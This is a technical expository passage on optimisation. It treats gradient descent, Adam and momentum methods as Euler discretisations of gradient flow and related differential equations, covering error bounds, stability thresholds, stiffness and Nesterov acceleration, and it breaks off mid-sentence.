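# Adam and other gradient-based training rules as Euler discretisations of differential equations

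## Training rules, differential equations and Euler's method

Training a machine-learning model means searching for parameter values that make a loss function small. The parameters θ are a list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and the loss f(θ) is a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. A training rule, or optimiser, starts from an initial θ and changes it in discrete steps. The most common rules for neural networks use the gradient ∇f(θ), the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, which points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

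Mathematicians also study these rules through differential equations, which describe quantities that change smoothly. Orvieto and Lucchi (2019) note in *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms* that the connection goes back at least to 1958. The link is Euler's method, an eighteenth-century way to approximate the solution of a differential equation, which advances in discrete steps as a training rule does. In this view, the training rule approximates a smooth curve, and the learning rate is the time step.

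### Gradient descent and Adam

Gradient descent is the simplest of the rules. With k for the step count and s for the step size, or learning rate, it is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − s∇f(θₖ).

For the one-parameter loss f(θ) = θ²/2, the gradient is θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − s. Starting from 1 with s = 0.1, the parameter goes to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on towards the minimum at 0. The exact gradient takes a lot of computation on a large dataset, so practitioners usually estimate it from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Much of the work on differential equations starts with the exact gradient.

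One number s has to serve every parameter at once. It must keep training stable and still make rapid progress, which, as Heredia (2026) observes in *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians*, can be a delicate matter of tuning. Adam, the rule that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), gives each parameter its own effective step. For k = 1, 2, 3, … it computes

gₖ = ∇f(θₖ₋₁)

mₖ = β₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₖ

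vₖ = β₂vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²

m̂ₖ = mₖ / (1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂ₖ = vₖ / (1 − β₂ᵏ)

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − s m̂ₖ / (√v̂ₖ + ε).

Both m and v start at zero, and every operation acts on each coordinate separately. The variable m is a running average of the gradient. Each step multiplies the old m by β₁ and adds 1 − β₁ times the new gradient, so the weight on any one gradient fades geometrically. The variable v is the same kind of average for the squared gradient, with β₂ in place of β₁. Thus m estimates the gradient's mean and v its uncentred variance. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Kingma and Ba suggested s = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. At those values, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand or so.

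Dividing by √v̂ makes the step nearly independent of the gradient's scale. If every gradient becomes c times larger, so do m̂ and √v̂, and the factor cancels. The division also keeps the steps small, because the ratio m̂/√v̂ is usually at most about 1 in size, so a parameter moves by roughly s or less. Kingma and Ba give an exception for a parameter whose gradient was zero on every step before the current one. Their bound for that case is about 3.2s at the default settings.

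The divisions by 1 − β₁ᵏ and 1 − β₂ᵏ are Adam's bias correction. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains them with a linear loss, whose gradient is a constant b. In that case mₖ = (1 − β₁ᵏ)b and vₖ = (1 − β₂ᵏ)b². Both are too small early on because they started at zero, and the divisions restore b and b². With β₂ = 0.999, v would otherwise need on the order of a thousand steps to settle. The shortfalls also differ in size. After one step at the default settings, the raw averages are 0.1b and 0.001b², and an uncorrected update would move the parameter by about 3.2s instead of s.

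According to *Adam Simplified* (2025), practical implementations of Adam all include bias correction, which the paper argues acts as a hidden learning-rate schedule. The schedule becomes explicit if we keep the raw m and v and multiply the learning rate s by √(1 − β₂ᵏ)/(1 − β₁ᵏ). Kingma and Ba recommended this rearrangement for efficiency, although it rescales ε slightly. At the default settings, the multiplier starts at 0.32, drops to about 0.15 around step 12, climbs back to 0.8 by step 1,000 and then approaches 1.

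A different rearrangement is more useful once time becomes continuous. Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, derive the exact identity

m̂ₖ₊₁ − m̂ₖ = [(1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵏ⁺¹)] (gₖ₊₁ − m̂ₖ),

and a matching one for v̂. The corrected average is therefore a running average in its own right, except that its weight on the newest gradient begins at 1 and declines towards 1 − β₁. Their subject, AdamW, is the version in wide use for large language models. It adds a separate pull of the parameters towards zero, and with that pull switched off it is Adam.

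### Differential equations and forward Euler

An ordinary differential equation specifies a velocity at every point:

dθ/dt = F(θ).

Given a starting point, the problem is to find the curve θ(t) that begins there and has the prescribed velocity at each moment. There is exactly one such curve if F is locally Lipschitz continuous (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021, *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*), meaning that near any point, the difference in F between two places is at most a constant times the distance between them. The curve may still go to infinity in finite time.

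The curve rarely has a formula, so one approximates it. Forward Euler evaluates the velocity at the current point, travels in a straight line at that velocity for a time s, and then evaluates again:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + sF(θₖ).

After k steps of size s, the elapsed time is t = ks. When F = −∇f, the scheme is gradient descent and the differential equation is gradient flow. The scheme is called "forward" to distinguish it from backward Euler, which uses the velocity at the end of each step and so requires solving an equation to find that endpoint.

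### Local and global error

Euler's method errs because the velocity changes during a step while the method holds it constant. The local error is the mistake in a single step that begins exactly on the true curve. Taylor's theorem gives

θ(t + s) = θ(t) + sθ′(t) + ½s²θ″(t) + …

and Euler keeps only the first two terms, so the local error is about ½s²θ″(t), or order s². For gradient descent Orvieto and Lucchi bound it by ½s² times the largest gradient times the largest curvature along the way. Conventions vary here. The textbook chapter *Euler's method*, for one, divides the local error by s and so quotes it as order s.

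The global error is the gap between the method and the curve at a fixed time t. Reaching t takes t/s steps, and each contributes an error of order s², which suggests a total error of order s. Halving the step should then halve the error. It very nearly does in an example from lecture notes at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), where halving the step three times, from 0.1 to 0.0125, reduces the error at the endpoint from 0.0138 to 0.0065, 0.0032 and 0.0016.

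But local errors do not simply add up. One imperfect step puts the method on a neighbouring solution curve, and from then on the equation itself can widen the gap. Suppose that the local error is at most Cs² and that F has Lipschitz constant L. Two points a distance E apart then have velocities that differ by at most LE, so the error after k + 1 steps satisfies

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + sL)Eₖ + Cs².

Unrolling this from E₀ = 0 gives a geometric series, and because 1 + sL ≤ exp(sL) the sum is at most

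Eₖ ≤ (Cs/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

This is the standard bound, and *A Global Error Bound for One Step Methods* gives a form of it that also covers more accurate schemes. The bound goes to zero in proportion to s when t is fixed, but it soon becomes useless as t grows with s fixed. With L = 1, the factor exp(Lt) − 1 is 1.7 at t = 1 and about 22,000 at t = 10.

The exponential is a worst case, as two examples show. Suppose dθ/dt = θ and dθ/dt = −θ both start from θ = 1 and are solved with Euler steps of s = 0.1. For the growing equation, the error is 0.12 at t = 1 and 9.3 at t = 4. For the decaying equation, it is 0.019 at t = 1 and 0.0035 at t = 4. The errors differ even though L equals 1 in both, because neighbouring solutions of the growing equation spread apart, while those of the decaying equation draw together and so shrink earlier errors.

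Elkabetz and Cohen bounded the step size that keeps gradient descent within a chosen distance of the differential equation's solution. If the loss is strongly convex (it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction), one step size works for all time. If the loss is merely convex, the step size their bound allows shrinks like 1/t, where t is the length of time the iterates must stay close to the solution. For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, it can shrink exponentially in t.

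### What the equation is good for

Despite these weak general guarantees, the equation is useful mostly because it makes proofs easier. A typical convergence proof involves defining an energy, such as the loss plus a term for the speed of motion, and showing that it decreases. Along a smooth curve, the chain rule gives the exact rate of change, dE/dt = ∇E · F, so it is enough to check the sign. A discrete step leaves a remainder of order s² that depends on the curvature of E and must also be controlled. Orvieto and Lucchi give the example of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, whose discrete convergence proof relies on algebraic tricks that do little to explain the acceleration. They add that it is often hard to carry a proof back to the discrete method, since an energy that works for the equation may not yield one that works for the steps.

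A single system of differential equations can also cover many algorithms. *A General System of Differential Equations to Model First-Order Adaptive Algorithms* (Belotto da Silva and Gazeau, 2020) studies one with four adjustable coefficient functions. One choice of these functions gives the Adam equation, and others give momentum methods. A theorem about the system applies to every equation in this family that meets the theorem's conditions.

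Results about the differential equation can sometimes be carried back to the discrete rule. Elkabetz and Cohen started from an analysis of gradient flow on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearities. By bounding the Euler error, they proved that gradient descent itself reaches a global minimum efficiently from almost every random starting point near zero.

### Three claims in one sentence

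Belotto da Silva and Gazeau write that "Adam is an Euler discretization" of their system. A sentence like this can be used to make three claims: that the update and the Euler scheme are the same formula, that the steps converge to the solution curve as the step size s goes to zero, and that the steps stay near the curve at the step sizes people use in practice. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different support.

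Matching Adam's formulas to an Euler step takes some adjustment. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau move ε inside the square root, reorder the updates and accept a small mismatch in the bias correction. Even so, such a match is easy to obtain, whether the optimiser is good or bad, because any rule of the form θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + sF(θₖ) is an Euler step for dθ/dt = F(θ). Any rule can be written in this form at a given s by defining F as the displacement divided by s. This includes rules with memory, since one can stack θ, m and v into a single vector and let F depend on time.

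The content lies in which equation stays fixed as s shrinks. Numerical analysts have a condition for this, consistency: as s goes to zero, the velocity in the scheme must tend to the velocity in the equation. Take Adam's average m without bias correction and write its update as

mₖ₊₁ = mₖ + s · [(1 − β₁)/s] · (gₖ₊₁ − mₖ).

At s = 0.001 and β₁ = 0.9, the coefficient (1 − β₁)/s equals 100, so the update of m is an Euler-type step for dm/dt = 100(∇f(θ) − m). Here m averages past gradients over about 0.01 units of time, or ten steps. If s is halved, β₁ has to rise to 0.95 to keep the same equation, and the 0.01 units then span twenty steps. If β₁ stays at 0.9 instead, the coefficient doubles to 200. As s shrinks further, the coefficient grows without bound and the averaging time falls to zero. Each update is still an Euler step for some equation, but that equation changes with s.

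Convergence as s goes to zero is a theorem, but it requires specifying how β₁ and β₂ depend on s. Wang and Ning require (1 − β₁)/s and (1 − β₂)/s to approach fixed positive numbers. The exact formula matters less. Both β = 1 − s/α and β = exp(−s/α), where α is the time constant of the memory, lead to the same equation, and *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) treats the choice between such formulas as one of convenience. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) restates a limit theorem that Barakat and Bianchi proved for Adam with noisy gradients. If successive iterates are joined by straight lines, the resulting path converges in probability to the solution of the equation as s shrinks, uniformly over any bounded stretch of time. The restriction to bounded time matters because of the exponential constant above. The limit theorem alone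 does not establish whether s = 0.001 is small enough for the path to be close to the solution.

Showing that the discrete and continuous trajectories are close at a working step size therefore requires either an explicit error bound or a measurement. Measurements have given mixed results. Heredia found that discrete Adam agreed well with continuous models on variants of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, but this problem is very different from training a neural network. For gradient descent on networks, Miyagawa (2022), in *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance to gradient flow directly. In a run at a learning rate of 0.01, the gap stayed within about 1% of the size of the parameter vector, and most of it arose in the first 100 steps. At 0.1, the gap blew up. Elkabetz and Cohen found that reducing the step size on simple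 networks changed the trajectory only slightly.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) report that gradient descent on neural networks typically ends up oscillating, and that gradient flow is a poor approximation once it does. In one of their runs, an image classifier trained at a constant step size of s = 0.01, the oscillations began around step 2,900.

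## Gradient descent as Euler steps along gradient flow

To get from gradient descent to its differential equation, move θₖ to the left-hand side of the update and divide by s:

(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/s = −∇f(θₖ).

If θₖ is the position at time ks on a smooth curve θ(t), the left-hand side is the curve's average velocity over one step. As s goes to zero, this becomes the derivative, and the result is gradient flow:

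dθ/dt = −∇f(θ).

By the chain rule, df/dt = ∇f · dθ/dt = −‖∇f‖², so the loss falls along the flow until the gradient vanishes. A step of gradient descent comes with a weaker guarantee. If the curvature of f is nowhere larger than L in size, then

f(θₖ₊₁) ≤ f(θₖ) − s(1 − sL/2)‖∇f(θₖ)‖²,

which ensures a decrease only when s is below 2/L.

Backward Euler takes the gradient at the end of the step instead: θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − s∇f(θₖ₊₁). In optimisation, this scheme is called the proximal point method, and its next iterate is the z that minimises f(z) + ‖z − θₖ‖²/(2s). Setting the gradient of this expression to zero gives the backward Euler formula, as *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) shows. The loss cannot go up, whatever the step size, because z = θₖ is one of the candidates. *From Optimization to Sampling Through Gradient Flows* (2023) contrasts this with forward Euler, which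 needs a smooth loss and a small enough step.

### One curvature

Take the loss f(θ) = λθ²/2, whose curvature is λ everywhere. The flow from θ₀ is θ(t) = θ₀ exp(−λt), while gradient descent gives θₖ = (1 − sλ)ᵏθ₀. In the time of one step, the flow multiplies θ by

exp(−sλ) = 1 − sλ + (sλ)²/2 − …,

and gradient descent keeps the first two terms. Only the product sλ matters for the comparison. Starting from θ₀ = 1, the numbers are:

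| sλ | Gradient descent: factor per step | Gradient descent after ten steps | Gradient flow at the same time | Backward Euler after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.386 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.00098 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.349 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000024 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 2.59 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000012 |

At sλ = 0.1 the steps run slightly ahead of the flow, because the flow slows down during each step. At sλ = 1 gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step, while the flow still has 37% of the distance to go, so the step is perfect for optimisation even though it approximates the flow poorly. Scieur, Roulet and colleagues (2017), in *Integration Methods and Accelerated Optimization Algorithms*, note that numerical analysts want an accurate curve over a finite time, whereas people doing optimisation want only the point where the curve ends up.

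At sλ = 1.9, each step jumps over the minimum and lands 90% as far away on the other side. The distance shrinks at the same rate as at sλ = 0.1, even though the step size is nineteen times as large. At sλ = 2.1, each step lands 10% further from the minimum than the last, so the iterates diverge.

The iterates shrink when |1 − sλ| < 1, which for positive λ means

λ < 2/s.

The stability threshold is λ = 2/s, where gradient descent alternates between θ₀ and −θ₀ forever. This is a curvature of 200 for a step size of 0.01, and 2,000 for a step size of 0.001. Backward Euler has no such limit on this loss, because each step multiplies θ by 1/(1 + sλ), which lies between 0 and 1 for every positive sλ.

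Gradient flow has no such threshold, because s does not appear in its equation. The flow cannot overshoot here, since its velocity falls to zero at the minimum, and it cannot diverge, since its loss never rises. Overshoot, oscillation and divergence all come from the discretisation. This is consistent with Euler's method converging as s goes to zero, because for any fixed λ, a small enough s brings sλ well below 2.

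With many parameters, the curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. On a quadratic loss, the component of θ along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like the one-parameter example, with the eigenvalue as λ. Gradient descent is therefore stable if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/s. A neural network's loss is only approximately quadratic near any point, and Cohen and colleagues stress that the sharpness often rises above 2/s during training without causing divergence.

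### Two curvatures and stiffness

Now let the loss be ½(100x² + y²), which is steep in x and shallow in y. Along the flow, x decays as exp(−100t) and y as exp(−t). By t = 0.1, x is down to 0.00005 of its starting value, while y has lost only a tenth. From then on the flow moves slowly and almost entirely along the y axis, and quite long Euler steps would follow it accurately. But the threshold in x still applies, so with any s above 0.02, the tiny remaining x grows in magnitude at every step until it dominates.

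Numerical analysts call such an equation stiff. The steep direction limits the step size, while the flat direction determines the training time. The flow takes a time of ln 100, or about 4.6, to reduce y to 1% of its starting value. At no more than 0.02 per step, that is about 230 steps. If L is the large curvature and μ the small one, the number of steps is roughly (L/2μ) ln 100. Scieur and colleagues liken stiffness to bad conditioning, the term in optimisation for a large ratio L/μ.

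They also derive the best fixed step for this kind of problem, 2/(L + μ), which makes the slower of the two coordinates shrink as fast as possible. Here it is 0.0198. Both coordinates then shrink by about 2% per step, and y reaches 1% after 231 steps. The more cautious choice s = 1/L = 0.01 brings x to zero in one step but needs 459 steps for y. At the best step size, gradient descent follows the flow only in the flat direction, y. In the x direction sL is 1.98, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks by only about 2%, whereas the flow would shrink it by 86% over the same interval.

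Backward Euler could take s = 1 on this loss. Each step would divide x by 101 and y by 2, and seven steps would be enough. These steps are easy to compute for a quadratic, but for a neural network each one would be a training problem in itself. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* notes that implicit steps are still sometimes worth the extra computation in optimisation, as they are for stiff equations.

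### How long descent follows the flow

The standard error bound for Euler's method, with its factor exp(Lt), is too pessimistic for gradient flow, because only downward curvature drives neighbouring solutions apart. Elkabetz and Cohen use a sharper theorem, in which the exponent depends on the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian near the flow's path. Call minus that eigenvalue m. Suppose that within a distance δ of the path the Hessian's norm is at most β and the gradient's at most γ. If both start from the same point and m is not zero, gradient descent stays within δ of the flow up to time t provided that

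s < δm / [βγ(exp(mt) − 1)].

The factor exp(mt) makes the permitted step so small for non-convex losses. For strongly convex losses, where m is negative, the permitted step never falls below δ|m|/(βγ). In the one-parameter example this limit is δ/[λ(|θ₀| + δ)], which is less than 1/λ and so safely below the stability threshold.

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) gives an example of the borderline case, a convex loss without strong curvature. For gradient descent without noise and with step size s ≤ 1/L, the paper bounds the gap to the flow by ½LsT up to time T. Each step adds an error of at most ½Ls², and there are T/s steps. The bound has no exponential factor because, on a convex loss, steps of this size never push two points further apart.

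Elkabetz and Cohen show that no proof can remove the exponential for non-convex losses in general. They construct a loss on which the flow first crosses a region where the loss curves downward at different rates along two coordinates. There gradient descent picks up an error proportional to s. The flow then enters a region where the loss curves downward at the same rate along both coordinates, and the error grows exponentially. Unless s is exponentially small, no iterate of gradient descent comes within δ of the flow's position at the chosen time.

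The same problem can arise in neural networks. In a network of three or more layers, multiplying one layer's weights by a large number and dividing another's to compensate leaves the output unchanged, but can make the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue as negative as one likes. Gradient flow from a start near zero avoids such places because it preserves the balance between layers. For networks with linear layers, Elkabetz and Cohen prove that the lowest eigenvalue along such a path starts only slightly negative and rises to zero or above if training converges to a global minimum. They prove a similar bound for networks with rectified linear units, a common activation that sets negative inputs to zero (or shrinks them, in its "leaky" form), but this bound holds only inside regions where the loss is smooth.

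From this, Elkabetz and Cohen derived a convergence theorem for gradient descent on deep linear networks. The theorem assumes a single output, squared loss, inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, and a balanced start. For three layers and the most favourable starting point, it permits a step size of only about 2 × 10⁻²¹. In experiments on three-layer networks trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits, they compared a step size of 0.001 with ones 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, matching the runs by elapsed time. The runs drifted apart by much less than the distance they had travelled. This is decent evidence that the theorem's limit on step size is far stricter than necessary, though at a step size of 0.001 the sharpness would have to reach 2,000 before training became unstable.

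*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports an experiment that trained a fully connected network to 99% accuracy, once along the flow, computed with a more accurate Runge–Kutta integrator, and again by gradient descent at a range of step sizes. Each run of gradient descent tracked the flow closely until the sharpness reached 2/s. The approximation therefore breaks down in this network at the same threshold as in the quadratic example.

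### Predicting and reducing the error

Miyagawa gives a formula for the gap itself, where Elkabetz and Cohen give an upper limit. To leading order in s, the flow minus gradient descent after k steps is

(s²/2) Σ H∇f,

where H is the Hessian and the sum runs over the flow's positions at the start of each step. These are just the local errors of Euler's method added together. Steep, sharply curved stretches contribute most, which fits Miyagawa's finding that most of the gap arose in the first 100 steps.

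The formula holds for a fixed number of steps as s shrinks. Over a fixed time, it becomes inaccurate because it ignores how the dynamics shrink or amplify earlier errors. In the quadratic example with sλ = 0.1, it predicts a gap of 0.033 after ten steps, but the true gap is 0.019 because the upward curvature has shrunk the earlier errors. On a downward-curving stretch, the formula would underestimate the gap. Miyagawa's condition on the step size also ignores this effect, so it has no exponential in t and does not contradict the worst case above.

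Miyagawa then subtracts a counter-term, (s/2)H∇f, from the flow's velocity, which is equivalent to adding (s/4)‖∇f‖² to the loss. This cancels the leading error and leaves a local error of order s³. In the quadratic example, the corrected curve reaches 0.350 after ten steps, compared with 0.349 for gradient descent, so the gap falls from 0.019 to 0.001. The term doesn't help past the threshold, since at sλ = 2.1 the steps diverge while the corrected curve decays even faster than the original. *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis* (2025) extends the cancellation to momentum, up to any chosen order in s.

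Miyagawa's most precise test used a small network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images at every step, with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Adding the same constant to every weight in the last layer does not change this network's predictions, so only weight decay changes the average of those weights. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, gradient flow predicts that this average shrinks at a rate of 0.001 per step. The corrected equation predicts 0.0010005, and Miyagawa measured 0.00100050035. The match is close, but it is little evidence about harder parts of training, because in this direction the network reduces exactly to the one-parameter quadratic, with the weight decay as its curvature.

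### Errors that build up in flat directions

Where the loss is flat, nothing pulls the iterates back towards the flow, so small errors can accumulate into a different outcome. This happens in a layer followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard range. Multiplying the layer's weights by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector. The flow therefore turns the vector without lengthening it, and weight decay shrinks its length to zero. But a straight step perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it, by Pythagoras' theorem. Miyagawa shows that the corrected equation captures this lengthening. If the gradient, measured at unit weight length, settles at a nonzero size c, the squared length settles near c√(s/2w), where s is the step size and w is the weight decay. Gradient flow instead predicts a length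 of zero, however small the step size.

Discretisation can also change which minimum training reaches. In a network with two weights and the loss ½(ab − 1)², every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is a² + b². Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but one step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − s²(ab − 1)². As long as s|ab − 1| is below √2, every step taken where ab ≠ 1 makes the two weights more equal in size, and minima with more equal weights are flatter. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, the flow ends at a sharpness of 4.47, while gradient descent ends at 4.42 with s = 0.1 and at 3.65 with s = 0.4. Both gradient descent runs end with a sharpness below 2/s, so that threshold does not explain why they reach flatter minima.

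*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) establishes the effect for shallow linear networks, where the flow conserves a similar quantity. In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) track the effect during training by considering, at each step, how sharp the final minimum would be if training switched to gradient flow from then on. They prove that this sharpness only decreases under gradient descent for networks whose weights are single numbers, and they observed the same in practical architectures, even while the loss was oscillating.

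## Heavy ball and Nesterov momentum as second-order equations

Gradient descent uses only the current gradient and needs many steps on a stiff loss. Momentum methods need fewer because they carry part of each step over into the next. Their small-step limits are second-order equations, in which the gradient determines the acceleration of the parameters instead of their velocity.

### From a rolling ball to the heavy ball method

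Boris Polyak introduced the heavy ball method in 1964. Its update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁) − s∇f(θₖ),

where the momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. Setting β to zero gives gradient descent. Orvieto, Kohler and Lucchi (2019), in *The Role of Memory in Stochastic Optimization*, recount that Polyak motivated the rule as the discrete version of a differential equation from mechanics. Picture a ball of unit mass at position θ. The loss pushes it downhill with force −∇f(θ), and friction resists its motion with force −γθ′. Newton's second law then gives the heavy ball equation:

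θ″ + γθ′ + ∇f(θ) = 0.

According to *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026), inertia can carry the ball quickly across flat regions and out of local minima, while the friction term reduces oscillations. The loss can rise along the way, since a moving ball can roll uphill, but the total energy f(θ) + ½‖θ′‖² always falls because friction reduces it at the rate γ‖θ′‖².

Euler's method needs a first-order system, so introduce the velocity p:

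θ′ = p

p′ = −γp − ∇f(θ).

Write h for the time step, to keep it apart from the learning rate s. Now update the velocity first, and then move the position with the new velocity:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ − h(γpₖ + ∇f(θₖ))

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + hpₖ₊₁.

The previous position update means that hpₖ = θₖ − θₖ₋₁. Substituting the first line into the second therefore gives

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + (1 − hγ)(θₖ − θₖ₋₁) − h²∇f(θₖ).

This is the heavy ball method with momentum β = 1 − hγ and learning rate s = h². Deep learning practitioners usually write the rule as two lines, as *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis* does. The first line updates a stored vector that accumulates past gradients, and the second adds that vector to the parameters. The stored vector is h times the velocity p.

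Belotto da Silva and Gazeau call their version of this scheme forward Euler, but one of its two updates uses the value that the other has just computed. Orvieto and colleagues use the more exact name, semi-implicit Euler. Strict forward Euler would move the position with the old velocity, so the combined update would use the gradient from one step earlier, ∇f(θₖ₋₁) instead of ∇f(θₖ). The difference is large on stiff problems. With γ = 1 and a curvature of 100, strict forward Euler is stable only for learning rates below 0.0001, while the heavy ball method is stable up to about 0.036.

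For a quadratic loss with curvature λ, the heavy ball steps shrink when λ < 2(1 + β)/s. A momentum of 0.9 raises the stability threshold from gradient descent's 2/s to 3.8/s.

### The time step is the square root of the learning rate

Since s = h², the elapsed time after k steps is t = k√s, not ks as for gradient descent. A learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to a time step of 0.1, and with β = 0.9 the friction is γ = (1 − 0.9)/0.1 = 1. To follow the same equation at a learning rate of 0.0001, β has to rise to 0.99. The learning rate is a hundred times smaller, but the time step is only ten times smaller, so covering the same stretch of the curve takes ten times as many steps.

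The square root also makes the steps converge to the curve more slowly as the learning rate shrinks. The error over a fixed time is proportional to h, so halving the error requires quartering the learning rate. For f(θ) = θ²/2 with γ = 2, starting at rest from θ = 1, the exact solution at t = 1 is 0.736. Ten heavy ball steps with s = 0.01 and β = 0.8 reach 0.704, and twenty steps with s = 0.0025 and β = 0.9 reach 0.720.

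If β stays fixed while s shrinks, the limit is a different equation, gradient flow. The friction γ = (1 − β)/√s grows without bound, and the velocity settles almost at once to −∇f/γ. Each step therefore moves the parameters by about −s∇f/(1 − β), as in gradient descent with a learning rate of s/(1 − β), which is 10s when β = 0.9. Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan (2016), in *A variational perspective on accelerated methods in optimization*, describe gradient flow as the strong-friction limit of such mechanical equations.

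Friction also determines how long the method remembers gradients. Solving the equation for the velocity, for a ball that starts at rest, gives

θ′(t) = −∫₀ᵗ exp(−γ(t − u)) ∇f(θ(u)) du,

so the time constant of the memory is 1/γ, or 1/(1 − β) steps. The weights in this integral add up to (1 − exp(−γt))/γ. Orvieto and colleagues observe that dividing by this total, to turn the sum into a true average, has exactly the same motivation as Adam's bias correction.

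The benefit of momentum is easiest to see on a quadratic. In a direction of curvature λ, the ball oscillates if the friction γ is below 2√λ, with an amplitude that shrinks as exp(−γt/2). With more friction, it approaches the minimum slowly without oscillating. Setting γ = 2√μ, where μ is the smallest curvature, makes the error in every direction shrink roughly as exp(−√μ t). The largest curvature L limits the time step to the order of 1/√L, so the number of steps grows as √(L/μ), compared with L/μ for gradient descent.

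On the stiff loss ½(100x² + y²), Polyak's choice of s = 4/(√L + √μ)² and β = (1 − √(μs))² gives a learning rate of 0.033 and a momentum of 0.67. Both coordinates fall below 1% of their starting values after 45 steps, compared with 231 for gradient descent at its best step size. However, x first swings out to 3.7 times its starting distance from the minimum before it begins to shrink.

### Nesterov's method and the 1/t² rate

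In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a momentum method with a stronger guarantee. It evaluates the gradient at a point yₖ slightly ahead of θₖ, and its momentum coefficient climbs towards 1:

θₖ = yₖ₋₁ − s∇f(yₖ₋₁)

yₖ = θₖ + [(k − 1)/(k + 2)](θₖ − θₖ₋₁).

For a convex loss with curvature at most L and a learning rate of at most 1/L, Nesterov's method guarantees that the gap between the loss and its minimum f* falls at least as fast as 1/k² after k steps, compared with 1/k for gradient descent.

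The heavy ball calculation already suggests the matching equation. Nesterov's coefficient is 1 − 3/(k + 2), or about 1 − 3/k. With t = kh this equals 1 − h(3/t), and comparing it with 1 − hγ gives a friction of 3/t. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, derive the equation with a Taylor expansion. Combining the two updates and dividing by h gives

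(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/h = [(k − 1)/(k + 2)](θₖ − θₖ₋₁)/h − h∇f(yₖ).

The left-hand side is θ′ + ½hθ″ to first order in h, and the quotient on the right is θ′ − ½hθ″. The θ′ terms of order one cancel, and the terms of order h leave

θ″ + (3/t)θ′ + ∇f(θ) = 0,

with the ball starting at rest. Replacing ∇f(yₖ) by ∇f(θₖ) changes only terms of order h², which disappear in the limit. Su and colleagues also prove that the steps converge to this curve: over any fixed time T, the largest distance between θₖ and θ(k√s) goes to zero with s.

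Their bound for the curve is

f(θ(t)) − f* ≤ 2‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/t²,

where θ* is a minimiser. Nesterov's bound for the steps is 2‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(s(k + 1)²). Putting t = k√s into the first bound gives the second, apart from the change of k to k + 1.

The proof for the curve takes only a few lines. Define the energy

E(t) = t²(f(θ) − f*) + 2‖θ + (t/2)θ′ − θ*‖².

Differentiating the squared norm produces the factor (3/2)θ′ + (t/2)θ″, which the differential equation turns into −(t/2)∇f. After one cancellation,

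dE/dt = 2t[f(θ) − f* − ∇f(θ) · (θ − θ*)].

For a convex loss the bracket is never positive, because the tangent plane at θ never lies above the loss at θ*. So E never exceeds its starting value of 2‖θ₀ − θ*‖². Since t²(f − f*) is at most E, dividing by t² gives the bound.

Su and colleagues show that friction of r/t guarantees the 1/t² rate if and only if r is at least 3, the constant used in the equation. With r = 1, for example, the rate fails for f(θ) = θ²/2. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau study a general family that contains both momentum equations, and give a rate of 1/t^(2r/3) for r below 3.

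Because the friction fades, the ball is heavily damped at first and later oscillates. On a one-parameter quadratic the loss falls only as 1/t³, whereas with constant friction it would fall exponentially. Su and colleagues therefore suggest restarting the method from time to time, which restores the friction. They show that a restarted scheme converges geometrically on strongly convex losses.

Orvieto and colleagues explain the acceleration through memory. In Nesterov's equation the velocity is

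θ′(t) = −∫₀ᵗ (u/t)³ ∇f(θ(u)) du,

and these weights add up to t/4, so the equation amplifies the average of past gradients more and more as time passes. They suggest that this amplification may also be why Nesterov's method becomes unstable when the gradients are noisy.

### Two methods with the same equation

Nesterov also has a version for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least μ everywhere. Its momentum is constant, β = (1 − √(μs))/(1 + √(μs)). Shi, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Acceleration Phenomenon via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, write it as

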